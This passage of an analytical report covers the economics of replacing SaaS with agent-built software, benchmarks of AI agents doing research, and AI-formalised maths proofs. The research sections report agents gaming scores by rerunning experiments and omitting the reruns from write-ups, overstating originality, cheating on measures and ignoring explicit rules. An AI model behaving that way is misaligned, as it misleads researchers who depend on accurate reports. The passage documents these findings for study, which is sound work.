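- The company finishes before the renewal date, so it never pays for both systems.

| Cost of the replacement | One-off | Per year | Three-year total | Three-year saving if this cost doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and user support | – | $250,000 | $750,000 | −$575,000 |
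| Security review and certification | $30,000 | $60,000 | $210,000 | −$35,000 |
| Engineers for the build | $125,000 | – | $125,000 | $50,000 |
| Moving data and connecting other software | $100,000 | – | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Hosting and backups | – | $30,000 | $90,000 | $85,000 |
| Model use | $20,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $125,000 |
| Total | $275,000 | $350,000 | $1,325,000 | |

Renewing costs $1.5 million over three years, so building saves $175,000. Onix-Systems' *How a California Health Insurer Moved Off Per-Seat CRM Fees* gives a formula for the break-even point:

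years to break even = one-off cost / (yearly subscription − yearly running cost)

Here that is $275,000 / $150,000, or a little under two years.

Maintenance staffing affects the result most. If the company needs two engineers so that one is always available, running the replacement costs more than the subscription and the build never pays for itself. If agents let one engineer do the job in half the time, the saving rises to $550,000. Doubling the security cost also makes building more expensive than subscribing, but only slightly. Building remains cheaper if any of the other costs doubles, and the cost of model use has the smallest effect.

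Three things outside the table can change the answer too:

- **A discount.** The procurement manager in Citrini's story got 30% off. That would cut this renewal to $350,000, exactly what the replacement costs to run, so the build would never pay back its one-off costs. The discount alone would save $450,000 over three years.
- **A delay.** If the company misses the renewal date and has to buy another year while already paying to run its own system, it ends up $325,000 worse off than if it had simply renewed.
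- **A breach.** If the replacement adds a 3% yearly risk of a breach that costs $2 million, the expected loss over three years is $180,000, slightly more than the saving.

The example omits what companies pay people to look after the vendor's product, and including it would favour building. Mukherjee puts the full cost of enterprise software at about four times its list price. Greenleaf Management, a property manager with about 55 employees, had a full-time employee and an outside consultant for Salesforce alone. If leaving the vendor also saved $100,000 a year in such costs, the three-year saving in the example would rise to $475,000.

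Both sides of the dispute are partly right about this company. Writing the software, including engineers and model use, accounts for only $145,000, or 11% of the three-year cost. But building is cheaper than renewing only because that cost is so low. Onix-Systems' *Custom CRM in 6 months* describes how five specialists took six months to build a customer database for a Californian health insurer in early 2023, before coding agents. If all five worked full time at $250,000 a year each, that work would cost $625,000. With no model use and everything else unchanged, building would then cost $275,000 more than renewing.

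Small contracts are different because nobody maintains the copy full-time. Atonom, a 45-person start-up, expects the replacement for its $40,000 Salesforce contract to cost $1,200 a year. That figure presumably excludes wages. If someone who costs $250,000 a year spends more than about six hours a week on the replacement, it costs more than the contract did.

### Legal limits on copying

Copyright protects a vendor's code, text and images, but in the United States and the European Union it generally doesn't protect what a program does. World Programming, a British company, copied the functions of the statistics software SAS without seeing its source code. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that copyright doesn't cover a program's functionality, and SAS's copyright claims in the United States also failed. But an American court ordered World Programming to pay $79 million, largely for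 obtaining a SAS licence dishonestly and then studying the software in ways the licence prohibited. Many SaaS contracts forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product, and some clauses are broad enough to cover a copy for internal use. EU law gives a licensed user more freedom to observe and test a program, whatever the contract says. Patents, trademarks and protected designs can also restrict a copy. A copy is harder to defend legally if the agent worked from the vendor's own JavaScript files, as Alderson's did with Linear, than if it saw only how the product behaves.

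### What companies say in surveys

In the largest survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among those whose organisations regularly use AI, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the function itself with coding agents. The figure was 41% in technology companies. It was nearly half among the few organisations that benefit most financially from AI, according to webindia123's *AI coding agents threaten to reshape software spending* (2026).

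That is a lot of companies, but a company that skipped one small add-on counts as much as one that dropped a major purchase. The question also doesn't cover cancelled subscriptions. Even if a third of companies skip a purchase, a vendor could keep nearly all its existing customers and lose new sales instead.

Retool's *The build vs. buy shift* (2026) reports that 35% of teams had replaced the functionality of at least one SaaS tool. Retool's press material omits the word "functionality", which makes it sound as if all of those teams had replaced a whole tool. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* describes these teams as 35% of "enterprises". Retool sells a platform for building internal tools, and it surveyed 817 of its own customers and other builders, who were far more likely than most people to have built something. But the survey dates from late 2025, so it misses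 most of what newer agents made possible.

A survey by the research firm Futurum is less dramatic. In *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026), 56.0% of 830 IT decision-makers preferred to build most of their applications in-house. Half a year earlier it was 56.6%. If better agents had changed many minds over the winter, the figure should have risen. (It is also hard to square with how much software companies buy, so it probably says more about preferences than about behaviour.)

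In conversations with chief information officers, IDC (2026) found that they weren't considering building their own core accounting or personnel systems but might build smaller applications around them. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said the running costs of AI had limited their use of it, and EY (2026) reports that most of the senior American executives it polled were rethinking their approach because of token costs. But those costs cover all their AI use, and in the example above, coding a single replacement is a small part of that.

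### Companies that have left, and companies that say they will

The clearest examples of replacement are at small firms. The Information's *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce* describes Greenleaf, which saved around $100,000 a year and pays about $300 a month to maintain its new application. Four other firms with 20 to 70 employees also ended contracts with Salesforce or its rival HubSpot within six months. One of them, the medical software company Hank AI, expects to pay about $500 a year instead of $40,000.

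According to 李, a few of Loka's clients cut their annual software costs by 40 to 80%. PYMNTS reports that range for these five firms, which can't be right for all of them because Atonom and Hank AI both expect to save at least 97% on the contracts they dropped, so 李's account fits better.

Curative is the best match for the example, because its contract was about as large and it took two months. But Turner gave the account himself on a podcast, and he didn't say how many engineers he used, which would largely determine whether he saved money.

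Large companies have more plans to replace software than finished replacements. Starbucks spends about $400 million a year on software and is building alternatives to a Microsoft inventory system and an IBM maintenance tool. Sirtori and Ford (2026), in *Starbucks taps AI to cut reliance on Microsoft, IBM software*, report that some of the company's own software could be in use by the end of 2027 if tests go well. Its technology team expected to cut software spending by about $10 million, or 2.5%, in the financial year to September 2026, but little of that saving can have come from the replacements, because they hadn't yet been rolled out.

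The drugmaker Sanofi has gone further and is moving work from ServiceNow to agents it builds with Claude Code and Cursor. Salesforce Ben reports that Sanofi claims to have saved millions of dollars this year. According to the fuller account, Sanofi's 80% reduction is a target that also covers work other software and outside contractors now do, although PYMNTS writes that Sanofi is cutting its ServiceNow use by 80%. Sanofi's agents also rely on a start-up's software and on data stored with the cloud company Snowflake, so some of the money will go to new vendors.

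Many customers who leave a software vendor don't build a replacement. Replicated chose another vendor. Oplign, which makes a tool for tracking job applications, used Claude to switch over a weekend from HubSpot to an open-source program with about 90% of the features. These moves hurt the old vendor as much as building a replacement would. They show that agents make switching easier, but they don't show that anyone can copy HubSpot.

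Klarna, a payments company, became famous for shutting down Salesforce. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said that people had misunderstood him. Klarna had dropped many SaaS products and built its own system to bring scattered company data together, but it hadn't replaced the products with a language model.

These accounts mention no firm that built a replacement and then went back to its old vendor. But most of the replacements date from 2026, so firms have had little time to switch back.

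### What vendors' results can tell us

If many customers were leaving, vendors' renewal rates should be falling. ServiceNow reported a 97% renewal rate for the first quarter of 2026, about the same as in earlier quarters. But its customers are mostly large enterprises, which find it hardest to leave.

The project tracker monday.com is closer to a mid-market product, and its results are less reassuring. Its net revenue retention fell from 113% to 108% in a single quarter, according to FinancialContent's *monday.com’s (NASDAQ:MNDY) Q3 2026 sales top estimates but stock drops* (2026). This measure compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, counting those who have left as zero. If 100 customers each paid the same amount last year, retention is 108% whether they all stay and pay 8% more, or five leave and the other 95 pay about 14% more. The fall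 could therefore mean lost customers, fewer users at each customer, or smaller price increases. The company's total revenue still grew by 19%, and it gained 204 customers that pay more than $50,000 a year.

Revenue retention can also weaken while customers use a product more. GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, disclosed that its users were deploying software roughly 35 to 45% more often, yet its revenue retention fell to 118%, its lowest as a public company. Activant blames per-user pricing, which brings in no extra revenue when the same number of developers do more work.

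So far, there is little sign that the biggest vendors' customers are paying for fewer users. According to Activant, ServiceNow's user numbers grew by 25% in the last quarter of 2025, and Salesforce's were also still rising. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, called its user licences "durable" in December 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

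Discounts are the hardest to observe because vendors rarely publish what individual customers pay. 李 says some large companies are shortening their contracts or pressing for better terms, but Benioff says Salesforce's contracts have become longer in every customer segment. Forrester's *SaaS As We Know It Is Dead* advises buyers to renegotiate, mainly because agents will change what vendors charge for. Microsoft raised list prices for its business office suites by 5 to 43% in July 2026 and added AI features to most of them, according to *The AI Surcharge on Your SaaS Renewal Is Rewriting the Build-vs-Buy Math* (Luke, 2026). A large customer may still have negotiated a bigger discount.

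Share prices have fallen much further than sales. ServiceNow's shares dropped by more than 24% in October 2026 after it reported that revenue had grown by 20.5%, according to 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*. Investors worried about its forecast that growth in contracted revenue for the coming year would slow from 20.5% to 18.5%. In Citrini's story, growth in ServiceNow's new contracts had slowed to 14% by the same quarter. The published figures show no such slump, though they cover all existing contracts, and that total would be slow to reflect a fall in new ones.

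Salesforce's shares fell by more than 10% on 2 December, although its revenue had grown by 13%. Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce had acquired, contributed $470 million of that revenue, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without it, revenue would have grown by 8 to 9%, about the same pace as in the previous two years. If five small firms dropped contracts of around $40,000 to $100,000 each, the loss would not be visible in quarterly revenue of $11.6 billion. Even losing 1,000 customers like Atonom would reduce revenue by only $10 million a quarter, or less than 0.1%.

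## Can agents carry out research and development projects that take weeks?

Agents can do some research that would probably take a person weeks, if someone else has chosen the problem and the agents can quickly test each idea against a score. They do much worse when experiments are expensive or when they have to decide which problem is worth working on. On everyday research tasks at OpenAI that take a person half a day, they still fail more than half the time.

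An agent rebuilding gotree could always learn the correct output by running the original program, but a researcher who wants language models to learn better from their mistakes has no finished version to run. Even the goal is partly open, since "better" could mean higher scores or the same scores with less computing power. The researcher also has to choose what to try. If the first idea fails, the idea may be bad, the code may have a bug, or the training run may have been unlucky, and deciding which explanation to pursue takes judgement.

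Earlier tests removed most of these choices. METR's *RE-Bench* has seven machine-learning tasks, which people and agents attempted under the same conditions. Each task comes with a starting solution and a way to score progress. In *PaperBench*, agents try to replicate 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference, with 8,316 separately graded items. The agent knows from the start what the method is and that it works. SWE-Marathon's machine-learning tasks also have goals that people set in advance.

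### Everyday research at OpenAI

OpenAI has estimated how often agents finish, without human help, the tasks that its own researchers give them. *Research acceleration* (2026) has the latest figures, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task.

The longer group stops at eight hours, or one working day. The last two rows of the table extend the figures to longer tasks with the same kind of logistic curve that METR uses for time horizons:

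| Human time of the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 40 hours (extrapolated) | 2% | 13% |
| 120 hours (extrapolated) | 1% | 7% |

In October, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of success by about 0.63. If this pattern held for longer tasks, an agent would finish about one in eight week-long tasks and one in 15 three-week tasks. The curve is based on only two points, so the last two rows are rough estimates.

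On the same curve, the 50% time horizon on OpenAI's tasks is a little over two hours. METR's November update put the best models' 50% time horizon at about a working week, nearly 20 times as long. The two figures may conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's estimates of human time are presumably for people who know its code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours could take a contractor from two days to more than a week.

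Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The overall rate can therefore rise without any improvement in the agents. If tasks were split evenly between these two kinds, the overall rate would be 52%. With three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would be about 66%.

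OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole rise since March. In the company's September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours required a person to intervene, according to The Rundown AI, and the success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Agents can still be very useful to researchers without finishing projects alone. In October, the average OpenAI researcher had agents running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. The median researcher said they would rather give up 40% of their team's staff than lose the best coding agents for three months. But Grendel1209 (2026) points out in a LessWrong post, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, that agent use at OpenAI had risen by about 900% since July while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A likely reason is that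 experiments need computing power, which is scarce however many agents write the code.

The evidence from Anthropic is more favourable. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. The Rundown AI cautions that the finding doesn't come from a controlled trial, and that outsiders can't see much of the evidence METR considered most useful, because Anthropic blacked it out. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Some of the ratings came from Claude. These figures suggest that agents speed up a laboratory's work, but they don't show whether an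 agent could take a project from an idea to a result.

### InnovationEval: can agents match a published discovery?

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests agents on a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, give the early answer that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

The task was to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the agents' methods with one from a recent paper, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours on GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. The agents decided everything else, including when to give up.

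Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even those gains seem to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

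Both agents nevertheless reported progress. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look good if the agent reports only the best run. If a method has no effect and runs score 50 points on average with a standard deviation of two, the best of ten runs will score about 53 on average. A reader who sees only that run will think the method added three points.

The agents knew why they were doing the reruns. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both agents also presented their methods as more original than they were. A researcher given these write-ups would have to go back through the experiments to learn that the project had largely failed.

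Epoch then tested two newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, though it didn't mention where the method came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still couldn't match the published result. So agents struggled to make a known idea work, as well as to come up with one.

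InnovationEval has used only the SDPO paper so far, and matching it is a very demanding standard because Epoch picked it after SDPO had already succeeded. Other researchers have surely tried to improve training and failed, and most of those failures never become papers. A good researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have failed. The results show that these agents couldn't produce a substantial advance on demand, but not that they are worse than a typical researcher.

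### How agents beat the ideas of 28 researchers

The strongest evidence for automated research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults in small open models. These include sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document it is reading.

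For each fault, four agents first survey the published research. Five others then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, picks a training method and writes a short paper describing it. Another model checks that the method follows the rules, such as a ban on copying answers from a stronger model. The faulty model is then trained with that method for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scores the result. The agent starts the next round in a fresh session, with notes on what it has already tried.

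The score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If training raises a model's score from 40% to 70%, it closes half of the gap to 100%. Each fault has three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combine their results with a geometric mean. A method that closes 64%, 64% and 8% of the gaps on three benchmarks therefore gets 32%, compared with 45% under an ordinary average. This makes it hard for an agent to do well by raising the score on only one benchmark.

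The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for models that exploit flaws in how their goals are measured. They didn't significantly reduce the models' scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also helped on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements held.

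For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for fixing seven of the faults. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea, which Chen and colleagues then built and tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents also had far more attempts, proposing 44 to 221 methods for each of the seven faults, while the researchers proposed one to seven. If every human idea and agent method had been equally likely to perform best, the agents would still have had about a 77% chance of winning all seven contests because they entered more ideas.

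Luck probably doesn't fully explain the agents' lead, because some of the margins are large. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful, the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed about 10%. But the headline figures can exaggerate the difference. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and human researchers closed 20%. This appears to compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea, and at least one human idea closed half of the gap.

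Chen and colleagues also propose a division of labour rather than a direct contest. People choose or build the benchmarks, agents search through many methods, and people refine the promising ones. This makes economic sense. At about $4 an hour each in model use, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the GPUs. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at the rate Anthropic paid.

If a researcher needed half a day to build and test each method, 150 methods would take 15 working weeks. However, much of that time would go into short attempts that hardly depend on each other, and METR tries not to count many short tasks as one long task. The agents did learn something from earlier attempts. When Chen and colleagues stopped them from reading each other's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23% to 17%, though the researchers ran each version only once.

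The agents mostly refined existing ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the same published approach. For someone who wants a less sycophantic model, a familiar method that works is as useful as a new one. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the scores were as good or better on the two faults they tried. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the new method did much better for one fault and worse for the other.

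In an earlier Anthropic project, agents worked on the more open problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents spent 800 hours in total on the problem and recovered 97% of the performance that the strong model would have gained from training on correct answers. This cost about $18,000. The project is probably the clearest example of agents doing weeks' worth of research, but it also had a fixed problem and a score the agents could keep improving.

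Agents can do this kind of work on a larger model too. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8. The comparison favors Sonnet 5 because it was working directly to improve its results on the audit that produced these figures, while Anthropic's training had to prepare the model for much more than ten faults.

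### Why a score was not enough

The agents in InnovationEval also had a score to improve, so a score alone can't explain why Anthropic's agents succeeded. Anthropic's agents could also try each idea with very little compute. 150 half-hour training runs take 75 GPU-hours. Epoch gave each of its agents 40 times as much, but they were trying to improve on a method that was already strong, and each experiment used too much compute for them to try hundreds of ideas.

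Anthropic's agents also had more room for improvement. They started with small models that had obvious faults, and they could search published research for remedies. Epoch's agents had no internet access and had to find something new, so combining known methods was much less likely to be enough.

Agents may do so well on large software copies because they were trained on checkable tasks, or because large copies are easy to split up. InnovationEval is evidence against the idea that such training is enough. The evidence better supports the second explanation, because Anthropic's agents could divide their work into half-hour experiments. But a single project can't settle the question, and Epoch's agents may have failed because the standard was so high.

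Agents do much better on *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a test with a more ordinary human comparison. It consists of eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designs each experiment and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming. Sherburn recruited at least two human experts for each problem and used the best expert's attempt as the standard.

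Sherburn estimates that the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Each Opus 5.5 attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models Epoch first tested, which may explain part of the difference from InnovationEval's results. The different standards also contribute, since matching a good researcher on a set problem is easier than matching a published advance.

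TasteVal also shows that the apparent speed of progress depends on the measure used. The best models have doubled their performance about every three months since December 2025 when measured by how efficiently they use computing power, but about every 15 months when measured by their final scores. The second figure is more relevant to a laboratory that cares most about the quality of the result.

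### Can agents choose what to work on?

In TasteVal, Sherburn chose the problems. Many research projects fail because somebody chose the wrong problem, and a team can then spend months doing good experiments on a question that doesn't matter.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models can judge which research is worth doing. Models read 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and predicted which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers' verdicts 60% of the time, but Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time.

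Guessing would score 50% on average. With only 92 pairs, it would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 tests, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance.

TASTE may underestimate what models can do. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* calculates that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objects that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Experts also disagree about what makes good research, even though Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only strongly held judgements. A bigger problem is that the test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. It would be better to carry out both projects in each pair and compare the results, but that would cost far more.

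Chen and colleagues found that agents did equally well with and without a researcher's idea to start from, across 30 runs of each kind. The idea only covered which training method to try first, so the result doesn't show that agents can do without people to set a broader direction, and it doesn't necessarily conflict with TASTE. The fault and the benchmarks were already chosen. An agent that started with a bad method could also find out within an hour and change course, whereas nobody can score a proposal for a new research project that quickly.

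The difference between improving a score and choosing a direction therefore depends largely on how soon a mistake becomes visible. An agent can choose badly 100 times and still succeed if each mistake costs half an hour. If it takes three weeks to learn that a project was pointless, the first choice matters much more. (In mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof, agents have more room for bad choices.)

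Agents have trouble changing course when they manage a whole project. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which two agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When reviews were critical, they added caveats to their findings and continued with unpromising work. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to ask for AI reviews. The experimenters call their findings tentative, and two agents are too few to estimate a success rate. But this behaviour would do more damage in a project that lasts weeks than in one that lasts hours.

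FrontierML, a benchmark from November, supports the same conclusion. Agents get 12 hours and powerful GPUs for each of its 25 machine-learning research challenges, and must design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). Because agents had only 12 hours per challenge, the result is weak evidence about what they could do in weeks.

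Agents may be starting to contribute research ideas inside AI laboratories. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still criticised agents' research judgement and credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These accounts are weaker evidence than a benchmark because outsiders can't see what the insights were or how much of the work people did. Still, benchmarks of older models could easily miss a recent improvement.

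### Who checks the result?

A research result is harder to check than a rebuilt program, which somebody can run, especially when an agent has a reason to make the result look better than it is. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of those agents, like Epoch's, reran the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

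Anthropic had good defences against cheating. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing the result, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. The agents also couldn't see the final benchmark, so a lucky score was less likely to be mistaken for a real improvement. Chen and colleagues did not report any of the cheating attempts as a successful method.

These defences depend on a good measure. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. In one, an agent exploited a weakness in the measure. In another, the agent reached the top of the scale almost immediately, so the score no longer separated good ideas from bad ones, and a person had to look at the work itself to learn anything.

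When there is no reliable way to measure a research result, people have to judge the argument for it, and they can miss mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that a company could conclude from automated research that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

A laboratory that gives an agent a three-week project therefore has to count the time people spend checking the work. The agent saves most of the three weeks if they can rerun the decisive experiment in an afternoon, but it could save much less if they have to read every log to find out which runs it left out.

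## Do the results carry over to work outside software?

The results carry over well to mathematics, where agents have recently finished work that would take people years, but much less well to professional work such as tax, where models of the same generation fail most assignments.

The usual explanation is that agents can manage very long tasks when a computer can check each step, and do worse when it can't. If this is right, how hard a task is for people matters less than how easily an agent can find its own mistakes. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind that proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) raises the possibility that models may be able to solve the hardest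 maths problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. People or agents write each theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier results or from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. Writing a proof in Lean takes far longer than writing it on paper, because it can't skip steps that a reader could fill in.

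An independent checker took under 28 minutes to check all 17 million lines of the finished proof, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Agents need this help because a single mistake can invalidate a long proof. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,511 smaller theorems. If agents had no checker and a 99.9% chance of proving each one correctly, with independent mistakes, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.999^29,511, or less than one in a trillion. With a checker, an agent learns straight away that a proof is wrong and can keep trying until one is right.

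### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer found a serious gap in it, and Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents formalised a known proof, meaning they rewrote it so that a computer could check it, and did not discover a new one.

Formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was still a very long job. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, holds a five-year grant to do it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days in August 2026, writing 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard called this extraordinary, but also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it,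 presumably because nobody doubted the theorem.

People did very little while the agents worked. Anthropic's day-by-day account, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, says that the only mathematics or Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. They also occasionally encouraged the agents or changed their priorities, for example by asking them to finish a theorem of Mazur's soon.

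But the agents relied on a great deal of earlier human work. They followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, adapted 106 files from earlier projects, and built on Mathlib, the Lean community's main library of proofs.

Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project, also had to change how the agents worked together. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of which theorems depended on which and duplicated each other's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University that keeps a shared map of these dependencies and helps agents decide what to prove next.

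The platform also kept each part of the project small. The finished proof has about 440 lines of Lean per theorem. Before anyone worked on a new theorem, other agents usually checked that its statement was true, which caught several false statements early.

The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening.

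### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The classification lists them all. About 100 mathematicians wrote its proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete version of the proof in Lean in October. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code.

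People were more involved than in the Fermat project. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and shows the initial blueprint given to the agents. If all 31 people had worked on all 24 days, their work would have totaled about two years. The true figure is probably lower, although the blueprint may have taken extra time to prepare.

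The agents couldn't just translate the published proof, because parts of it were wrong or incomplete. Most of the problems were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but the project had to make noteworthy departures from the published record in 34 places. The most serious problem was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and the Lean proof uses a different argument there.

Real figures for how long people need for such work are rare, but one exists for the odd-order theorem, a major part of the classification. Fifteen people spent six years formalising it, which would be 90 years of work if they had all worked full-time. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that a system of agents from a team at Tsinghua and Warwick universities formalised the same theorem and three later ones between 22 January and 2 August 2026.

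The comparison probably makes the agents look better than they are, because they could use libraries that didn't exist when the 15 people started. The system also paused for human input whenever it found something doubtful in the sources. But even a tenth of 90 years is nine years, which is far more than "many weeks".

Many parts of the Tsinghua project also depended on one another. The longest chain of dependent results had 458 levels, so a single unprovable result near the bottom could have blocked everything above it. Running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times faster, much less than the speedup dozens of agents could achieve if no part depended on another.

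### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. Unlike the other two projects, this one answered an open question.

Alpöge contributed much of the direction. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, he says he combined two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting and then guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. Claude took the lead from there. For example, for a sum over numbers up to X, it proposed chaining together about √X copies of one of the proof's main constructions, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

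*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who describes months of repeated work guided by an expert. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Kakaes contrasts this work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he adds that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. The proof is therefore strong evidence that an expert and an agent can do original research together, but weaker evidence that an agent could have done this project alone.

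People couldn't have confirmed the proof by reading it. Torres reports that written versions were more than 250,000 pages long, so Alpöge released only the Lean code and a short note. One expert told Quanta that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

The checking took a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

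- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
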